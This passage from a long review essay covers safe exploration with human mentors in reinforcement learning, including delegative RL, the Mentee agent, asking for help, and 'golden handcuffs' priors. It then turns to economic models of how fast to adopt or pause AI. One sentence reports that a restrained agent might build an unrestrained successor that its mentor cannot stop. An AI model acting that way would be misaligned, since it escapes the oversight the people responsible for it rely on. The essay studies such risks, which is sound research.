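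The guarantee depends on assumptions that many dangers don't satisfy. The agent must know L, and losses must grow gradually as situations become less familiar. In Diekert's reservoir, a slightly higher level of use can ruin everything, so no value of L would be large enough. Abstaining must also be harmless, which isn't true of a self-driving car in the middle of a motorway.

Liaw and Plaut also point out that no loss in their model is fully permanent. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds, but an agent with a million rounds can make up for it. This is why the boundary moves outward as T grows. If L is 1, the agent with a million rounds risks losing about 14 on one bad trial, a tiny fraction of what it could earn. If it fell into a trap that stopped all future rewards, it would lose up to a million, and having more rounds would only increase that loss.

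Because abstaining gives no information, the agent never corrects a false warning about the region outside the boundary. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a better algorithm could use good results in one cube to extend the trusted region around it, much as the safety envelope expands. If L is 2 and the agent knows that committing earns 0.6 at some point, it can't lose anything by committing within 0.3 of that point. If it finds a reward of 0.2 at the edge of that circle, its next safe step is only 0.1. The safe steps shrink to zero as the reward does, so the agent can't reach a better region beyond a band of small losses without taking a risk.

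## Does asking a mentor make learning safe?

An agent facing the two doors can't do well on its own, because nothing it sees beforehand depends on which door hides the trap. Suppose someone who knows the building is standing beside the agent. If the agent asks this person to choose and they take the left door, it has found the good door by asking one question. This person is a mentor, which is a person or system that an agent can ask to choose an act in its place. The mentor's choices depend on where the danger is, so they give the agent evidence that it couldn't safely collect by itself.

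The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In the trap example, suppose the mentor never takes the new act if it is a trap, and takes it half the time if it is harmless. If the agent asks once, there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance that the mentor takes the new act. The agent then knows the act is harmless and gets 11. Otherwise it stays with the safe act and gets 10, so its expected total is 10.4. If it keeps asking until the mentor takes the new act, its expected total is 10.73, almost as good as the 10.8 it would get if it knew from the start whether the act was a trap.

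The difficulty is knowing when to ask. An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor but never learns to act alone, while one that asks too rarely may fall into a trap when it acts without asking.

### Asking when an act might be unsafe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment responds to the agent's acts and how the mentor behaves. In each round, the agent either acts for itself or delegates to the mentor. If it delegates, it sees what the mentor did and what happened next.

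Kosoy requires the mentor to be "sane" in every state. A sane mentor never takes an action that lowers what a very patient agent could earn in the long run, and it takes the best action with at least some fixed probability ε. In an environment without traps, even a mentor that chooses at random is sane.

At regular intervals, the agent uses Thompson sampling to pick a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it. Before each act, it checks whether the mentor might take that act under every hypothesis still on its list. If so, the act must be safe, because a sane mentor never takes an unsafe one. If at least one hypothesis rules out the mentor taking the act, the agent delegates to the mentor. This works like the expanding safety envelope, except that the agent isn't stuck when it knows of no safe act.

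The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small cutoff η, so that a far-fetched possibility can't make it delegate forever. Each delegation then gives it at least a fixed amount of information about which hypothesis is true. The total information it can gain about N hypotheses is limited, so the expected number of delegations is at most about a constant times ln N/(ηε).

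Kosoy proves that the agent's regret per period shrinks to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1, which no agent could achieve at the two doors without a mentor's help. The bound on regret is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret falls by a factor of ten, and the total number of delegations rises about tenfold.

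The proof of the guarantee covers only environments with a finite number of states. Even there, the agent may drop the true hypothesis, with probability up to η(N − 1), and could then mistake a trap for a safe act. The bound on regret also grows with N^1.5, so a list of hypotheses a hundred times as long makes the bound at least a thousand times as large.

### Asking when there is more to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploring to a mentor. They meant it as an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents, which end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee can work in any environment that a computer could simulate. It has a prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. When it acts for itself, it does whatever it currently believes is best.

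Mentee is more likely to ask when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next few choices. If h stands for a possible environment together with a possible policy for the mentor, the information it gains from evidence e is

Σₕ P(h | e) log [P(h | e)/P(h)]

The information gain is zero if the evidence changes nothing and large if the agent's beliefs shift a lot. In the trap example, an agent that knows the mentor's habits expects to gain 0.17 bits about the trap from its first question (a fair coin toss gives one bit). If the mentor plays safe ten times in a row, the agent becomes almost certain that the new act is a trap and expects to gain only 0.016 bits from another question. Mentee calculates the expected gain from putting the mentor in charge for stretches of every length, because some facts show up only after a while.

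Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a constant discount factor, Mentee's probability of asking falls to zero and its policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's would. If Mentee kept asking at a steady rate, it would gain an infinite amount of information, but it has only a finite amount to learn. Once little is left to learn, it can predict accurately what would happen if the mentor took over, so it would detect if its own policy were earning less.

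The rule for asking also avoids the problem of dogmatic priors. An agent that expects punishment for disobeying a warning may avoid handing control to someone who might disobey it. Mentee asks because it expects to learn something, regardless of the reward it expects. If the mentor does the forbidden act and nothing bad happens, that refutes the warning.

But like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee covers only what happens from the agent's current position onward, so it still holds if Mentee goes through the wrong door on its own judgement. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is, but that Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief when it isn't asking the mentor.

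The agent Mentee outperformed the three asymptotically optimal agents in the simulated grid of traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked the mentor on an average of 6.7 percent of its steps. It earned more than the mentor because it could return to the reward dispensers they found together, while the mentor kept moving at random.

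The mentor made a large difference in this grid. Without help, an agent that acted on Mentee's initial beliefs should never have moved, because every unknown cell looked too dangerous to enter. But the mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps, so the experiment doesn't show how well Mentee copes with a fallible mentor.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make avoiding catastrophe the agent's only goal. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Let μₜ be the chance that its act at step t avoids catastrophe, given that there has been none so far. Over T steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

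μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the worst-case expected regret to approach zero as T grows, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

Requiring the total risk of catastrophe to approach zero is much stricter than the usual requirement that the average loss per step approach zero. Suppose an agent takes T steps, each with a 1/√T risk of catastrophe. The average risk approaches zero as T grows, but with 10,000 steps the risk is 1 percent per step, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving them all. The total risk approaches zero only if the risk per step falls faster than 1/T.

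The agent never observes μₜ, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that an act the mentor chose in one situation can be reused in a similar one and be nearly as safe as the right act there. If two inputs are a distance D apart, using the mentor's answer to one in place of the answer to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, for some constant L.

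This isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two acts is right in each section, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. If a million inputs arrive at random and the agent asks about only 1,000 of them, it has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. If L is 1, wrong guesses can each carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs an agent asks about falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

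They also prove that both aims are achievable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. For example, a doctor might treat every spot on a scan above a certain size, and the agent might know everything about this rule except the size. (For rules like this one, the inputs also mustn't be too concentrated.)

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor what to do on a small, random share of steps and lowers the weight of policies that predicted the wrong answer. On other steps, it picks a policy from the list and follows its recommendation only if the input is close enough to a recorded case in which the mentor chose the same act. Otherwise, it asks for help. Updating the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk from each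 mistake.

The mentor can be imperfect, but then the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is "almost always safe", and that people should perhaps avoid any use that has no such mentor.

### When mistakes change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs whatever the agent does. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the work to environments where each action affects the next state, some mistakes are irreversible, and the goal is reward as well as safety. They compare the total reward of an agent and a mentor who start in the same state and then act separately. If the mentor picks the good door and the agent picks the trap, the agent's regret grows with every step, so this standard lacks the gap in Mentee's.

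The proof turns one kind of learning algorithm into another in three stages.

1. An algorithm that learns the right act after every step becomes one that learns it only when it asks.
2. Adding a rule to ask in unfamiliar states gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any changes.

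The third stage works because the agent never sees its risk of catastrophe, so its behaviour can't depend on what we count as a catastrophe. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition that meets the similarity assumption. Plaut and colleagues choose a definition based on the chances of moving from one state to another, and use it to show that the agent visits nearly the same states as the mentor. Over T steps, the agent's loss of reward compared with the mentor is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, measured here as the sum of the differences in risk. If that regret is 0.001, the agent loses at most about 0.001 per step on average.

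Unlike Kosoy's result, this one covers environments with infinitely many states, where an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. But when states have many features, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. With n features, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is proportional to T^(−1/(2n + 2)). The table shows this factor without the constants.

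| Features | A million steps | A trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

This supports an objection by Liaw and Plaut, who study agents that abstain instead of asking. They argue that a capable mentor can be expensive, and that giving each AI system a human supervisor may be impractical as more systems are deployed. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of past cases so that it doesn't have to learn about every kind of situation by asking.

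The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two states are. Measuring this reliably is a major unsolved problem in machine learning. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help.

### Treating anything new as a threat

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the risk that an agent like Mentee will do something disastrous between questions. Rewards in the real environment lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the average reward the agent expects falls to −1 or below.

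If p is the probability that every reward from now on will be −L, the agent's expected average is at most

1 − (L + 1)p

When L is 1,999, a p of 0.1 percent is enough to make the agent ask the mentor. The agent has the same kind of prior as AIXI, so for any event that hasn't happened yet, it considers environments that behave normally until the event and then give −L forever. It gives these environments more weight if a short program can recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the shortest such program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event on its own judgement before a mentor has caused it. The L required doubles with each extra bit in the program.

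These warnings are false by design, and they resemble the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior. The agent can learn that they are false because a mentor can cause the event first, although the agent may need to see the event many times if L is very large.

To keep learning, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time. These handovers become rarer but longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, mentors are in charge about a fifth of the time around the millionth step and about 3 percent around the billionth. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent nearly matches or beats its best mentor on all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. No computer could run the agent exactly as they define it. They also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without such restraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

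### Does the mentor know the danger?

All these proposals rely on the mentor to avoid traps, and how reliable the mentor has to be depends on the stakes. In the trap example, suppose the mentor would take the new act with probability e even if it were a trap. Asking once was worth 0.4 with a perfect mentor, but it now also brings an expected loss of 0.2 × e × 10, so asking is worthwhile only if e is below 20 percent. If the disaster is worth −1,000, e has to be below about 0.2 percent.

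Cohen and colleagues reply that a mentor can avoid a danger without knowing about it. Some disasters require a long, strange sequence of acts that no sensible person would carry out, even one who didn't recognise it as dangerous. A supervisor who only vetoes the agent's plans would have to recognise the danger to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues accept that a veto is better if the supervisor can always spot the risk, because it interferes less with the agent.

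This is a good reply when the mentor is in a familiar situation. But agents ask for help in unfamiliar ones, including some that the mentor would never have got into. A careful driver may be unable to save a car that is already skidding. Kosoy's definition requires the mentor to be safe in every state, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how feasible this is when the mentor has to deal with the results of other policies' actions.

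An act can also be safe for a mentor only because the mentor rarely takes it. Kosoy's agent treats any act the mentor might take as safe, so it could do every day what the mentor does once a year. If the act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each time, the mentor's yearly risk is 0.1 percent and the agent's is 31 percent. Strictly, Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it assumes a sane mentor, who would never take the act, and few people would meet that standard.

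### Can the agent outdo its mentor?

Mentee did better than its mentor in the grid, and Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even if the mentor takes the best act only occasionally. If the new act in the trap example is harmless, a mentor who takes it one time in a hundred will eventually show the agent that the act can be taken every time. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms learn only from the mentor's choices, not from rewards, so they are guaranteed only to match the mentor.

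An agent can't learn about an act from a mentor who would never take it. If the mentor always plays safe, its choices are the same whether or not the new act is a trap, so the agent's probability of a trap stays at 0.2. The agent will avoid the act even if the mentor is wrong to fear it. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also couldn't reach a level of performance that none of its mentors can reach. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if designers can prove mathematically that those mentors are safe.

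### Who taught the mentor?

Kosoy argues that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge, but that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. Much of it is too complex or intuitive to write down, so it makes sense to learn it from a mentor. But the same question of safety applies to whoever first acquired the knowledge, who may have died in the process, as with the forager's mushrooms.

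Even so, moving the risk can greatly reduce it. If a thousand agents each test the same untried act and it is a trap, all thousand will be caught, but if they learn from a mentor who has seen the result of one test, there will be at most one disaster. This helps only if the disaster is local enough for someone to survive and teach the others.

A mentor has no experience to pass on about a danger that nobody has met. For example, the physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had to rely on calculation. A mentor can still help if it has better theories or safer experiments than the agent, but it has to learn about the danger in the same ways as the agent.

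## Should a society learn a technology's dangers by using it?

When a technology is new to everyone, no one has learned from experience which of its uses are dangerous. A society can use it and see what goes wrong, or hold back and hope to learn about the dangers in some other way. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for building projects that destroy natural areas and more recently for artificial intelligence. Their models lead to conflicting recommendations about how fast to go, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about where the information comes from and whether people can undo the harm.

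### The value of waiting

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The planners could keep the forests this year and still build the road next year, but they couldn't get the forests back after building it. Planners often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and build if the average looks good. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible choices too often, even for planners who don't mind risk, because it ignores what they could learn before they have to decide. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made the same case for delay.

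Suppose the agent in the trap example puts the chance of a trap at 5 percent and knows that a free, perfect report will arrive in one period.

| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Take the new act now | 10.45 |
| Wait one period, then take the new act without a report | 10.405 |
| Wait one period, then follow the report | 10.855 |

An agent that forgets the report compares the top two rows and takes the new act at once, but it should wait. The 0.45 difference between the bottom two rows is the *quasi-option value*, which is how much the prospect of information adds to the value of keeping an irreversible choice open. It equals the 5 percent chance of a warning, times the loss of 10 that the warning would prevent, times the discount factor of 0.9.

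Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this amount from the value of information for the whole decision. That value is 0.405 here, because an agent expecting no report would have taken the new act immediately, which is worth 10.45.

Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. In the example, the agent should take the new act at once if the chance of a trap is below about 1 percent, because waiting would mean giving up a period of higher rewards. If no report were coming, the cutoff would be 9.1 percent. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the concept as a correction for planners who ignore future information. Planners who already allow for that information shouldn't count quasi-option value again as a separate benefit.

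### When waiting teaches nothing

The argument for delay requires information to arrive during the delay. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. In the trap example, the quasi-option value is zero for an agent that can learn only by taking the new act.

Economists use *learning by waiting* for information that arrives over time whether or not a project goes ahead, and *learning by doing* for information that only the project can produce. Fisher and Hanemann accept that learning by doing strengthens the case for some development. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that learning by doing can remove the usual reason for delaying irreversible choices, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

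But Fisher and Hanemann doubt that learning by doing is the usual case. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. Biologists, however, can find out whether wild plants have medicinal uses by studying them, and clearing the land teaches them nothing. Fisher and Hanemann think most conservation disputes resemble the plant example, because the main uncertainty is about what development would destroy.

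Even if people can learn only by going ahead, they may not have to go far. Suppose a hundred identical towns each face the choice in the trap example, and there is a 20 percent chance that the new act is a trap for all of them. If every town takes it, they average 8.8, compared with 10 if none does. If one town tries it for a period and the others then act on the result, the average is 10.70, almost as good as the 10.8 from an immediate free report. (The town that goes first still expects only 8.8, so the others might have to compensate it.)

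The trial works because any disaster stays in one town. If a trap in one town would ruin all hundred, the trial would be worth 8.72 on average, slightly less than going ahead in every town at once. A small first step would then only delay the benefits, as it does with an unknown physical threshold.

### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, it causes damage in proportion to its capabilities in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

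They assume that society learns about the danger only by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at the same average rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so each year without a disaster is reassuring even if nobody uses the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40.

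Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ its arrival rate, and η the chance that a sector will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once

extra output now > μλη × (loss from being unable to switch back)

The right-hand side shrinks as people become less worried, and it is smallest in the sectors where misuse would do the least damage. Those sectors should adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until a disaster looks very unlikely. In most cases adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

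In the example, a disaster does damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. With the faster growth, the safest sector would start after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sector would have to wait longer.

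Faster growth can be a reason to delay adopting a technology, partly because a faster-growing technology can do more damage. In the example, the technology's growth rate of 3.8 percent is also close to the 4 percent rate at which people discount the future, so most of its value lies far ahead and a delay of a few years gives up little of it. Faster growth favors delay only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

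These dates depend on guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent figure by doubling the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk. They acknowledge that early adoption might make misuse more likely, or might teach people about it, which could justify trials in a few sectors.

### If use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely people use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted, so the planner learns nothing if no one uses AI.

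Let b be the benefit of full use per period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the discount factor. A planner who can't learn should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below b/d. If use reveals the harm and the planner can reverse it, Gans's payoffs imply that the planner should adopt AI fully when the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the cutoff rises from 25 to 39 percent. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 28 percent expects to lose 0.12 in the first period by using AI. In return, the planner has a 72 percent chance of learning that AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.65 today.

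Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can learn without adopting the technology. The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period if the payoffs are the same and laboratory tests would find a harm half the time.

| Source of information | Can the planner reverse adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
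|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | 69% | 42% |
| Laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible and use reveals harm, the chance to learn moves both planners towards partial adoption. The more optimistic planner holds back about a third of the possible uses so that it can decide on them after learning more. The more pessimistic planner, which would otherwise adopt nothing, adopts AI for some uses to find out whether the rest are safe.

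Gans argues that laboratory tests are informative when a product behaves in the laboratory as it does in the world. Regulators rely on such tests for drugs and building materials. The tests are less useful for harms that depend on how people respond to a technology and to each other. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour widely once everyone uses it. Tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. Generative AI might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, but help them over the longer term through personalised teaching.

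This is a good argument for learning from use, but it supports fast adoption only if the damage stops when people stop using the technology. Suppose instead that full use in the first period causes damage in both periods, whatever people do afterwards. The planner then can't act on what it learns, so the cutoff falls back to 25 percent.

The middle row of the table also depends on the assumption that less use means proportionally less damage. If a single use could cause the whole disaster, adopting 42 percent of AI would be no safer than adopting all of it.

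### A speed limit that responds to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both learning by waiting and learning by doing. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Scaling up can reveal dangers, and so can time spent at the same scale. Some side effects might appear only once a technology is both large enough and old enough.

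The firm is more eager than society because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell exactly what the firm has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which rule gives society the best worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the levels of eagerness it might have.

One proposed answer is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. At each date, the firm may go only as far as that path. The regulator raises the limit as good news comes in and leaves it unchanged after bad news. The firm pays no tax below the limit.

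An example shows why the firm can safely have this freedom. Suppose the next increase in scale would give society a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe and a harm of 30 if it is dangerous. Society should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 25 percent. A firm that gets the full benefit but bears only a third of the harm will go ahead if the chance is below 50 percent. If this firm holds back when the limit allows it to proceed, it must think the chance of danger is at least 50 percent, which is above society's threshold, so stopping is better for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society also benefits when the firm goes slowly to keep its options open.

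They also prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, this is the only rule among those with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. A regulator using any other of these rules could reach a point where switching to a different rule would never be worse and would sometimes be better.

These results don't determine how fast the limit should rise. The regulator still needs to estimate the probability of danger and what it will learn at each scale, and it must be able to measure the scale and enforce the limit. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, the limit will be too high, and a firm that is equally mistaken will expand up to it.

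Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that a 2023 open letter's call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The growth in knowledge supports their view that scaling is informative. The absence of harm is weaker evidence that a pause was a bad idea, because a gamble that turned out well may still have been too risky.

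### When does a pause lower the risk?

Extra time can also let people make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works if a dangerous technology can become safe while society waits. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when the benefit of extra time outweighs the danger of taking it.

The paper measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). An AI laboratory that pauses development still runs its current model, so some hazard remains. Safety research during the pause lowers the hazard of every later model.

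Let A be the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, m the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. If the laboratory resumes the same development path after the pause, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard, per month, by

mA − w

The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the future hazard it removes exceeds the hazard people face while learning. For a longer pause, the size of this reduction changes because the hazard falls as research proceeds, but the condition is the same.

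Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario covers the transition from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 40 percent. That reduction is therefore an assumption, not evidence that pausing works.

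With these inputs, m is about 0.086 at the start and w is only 0.00235, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Research would need to remove only 0.17 percent of the later hazard each month to keep an early pause from raising the risk. By month 15.9, the current model is so dangerous, and so little hazard lies ahead, that further waiting raises the risk. If the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety research during a 12-month pause at the start, the scenario's chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent.

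A delayed pause can be safer than an immediate one. Suppose that the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and that half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies by the end. The best time to start the pause is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. This is a form of learning by doing, because researchers need the stronger models to learn how to protect people from the strongest ones.

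Waiting can also reduce risk when nobody learns anything from it. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. In a version of the scenario where safety research has no effect, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. Gan warns that this assumes the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If catching up quickly is itself more dangerous, the benefit could disappear.

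The 75 percent figure is also contested. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, although they cover different events and periods. A lower figure doesn't change which pauses help if it reduces the hazard of standing still and the hazard ahead in the same proportion. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, and a regulator can't apply the condition without that number.

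### What evidence would settle it?

Most of the disagreement about how fast to adopt a technology comes from different assumptions about what reveals its danger and whether people can reverse the adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend slow adoption because time reveals the danger and some sectors can't switch back. Gans recommends fast adoption where use reveals the danger and people can reverse the adoption. In the worst combination, only large-scale use reveals the danger and nobody can undo the harm. A society should then go ahead only if large-scale use is worth the risk even without the information it would provide.

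People could study technologies already in use to find out where information about their dangers comes from. For each harm, they could check whether tests had found it before release and how many people were using the technology when it appeared. Harms that appear only among millions of users support Gans's assumption, while those that appear among a few thousand could be found in a small trial. But a list of harms that reached the public would make tests look less effective than they are, because it leaves out products that failed their tests and never went on sale. It would also leave out any catastrophe that nobody survived.

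To judge whether a technology's harms can be reversed, it is useful to know how long people took to notice past harms, how long they took to stop, and whether the damage then ended. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm students. A regulator could test this by withdrawing the models from a few schools early on. That would show whether schools can go back to the old technology, but not whether students recover what they lost. And if disasters arrive after a delay, as in Liski and Salanié's model, a successful withdrawal doesn't show that people stopped in time.

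Delay can be irreversible too. In *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, Viscusi (1985) finds that the risk of being unable to scale back later is a reason to start smaller, while the risk of being unable to expand is a reason to start bigger. In Gan's scenario, a rival would catch up if the leading developers stopped for about a year. A regulator considering a longer pause would therefore need evidence about how quickly the rival is advancing and how careful it would be if it took the lead.
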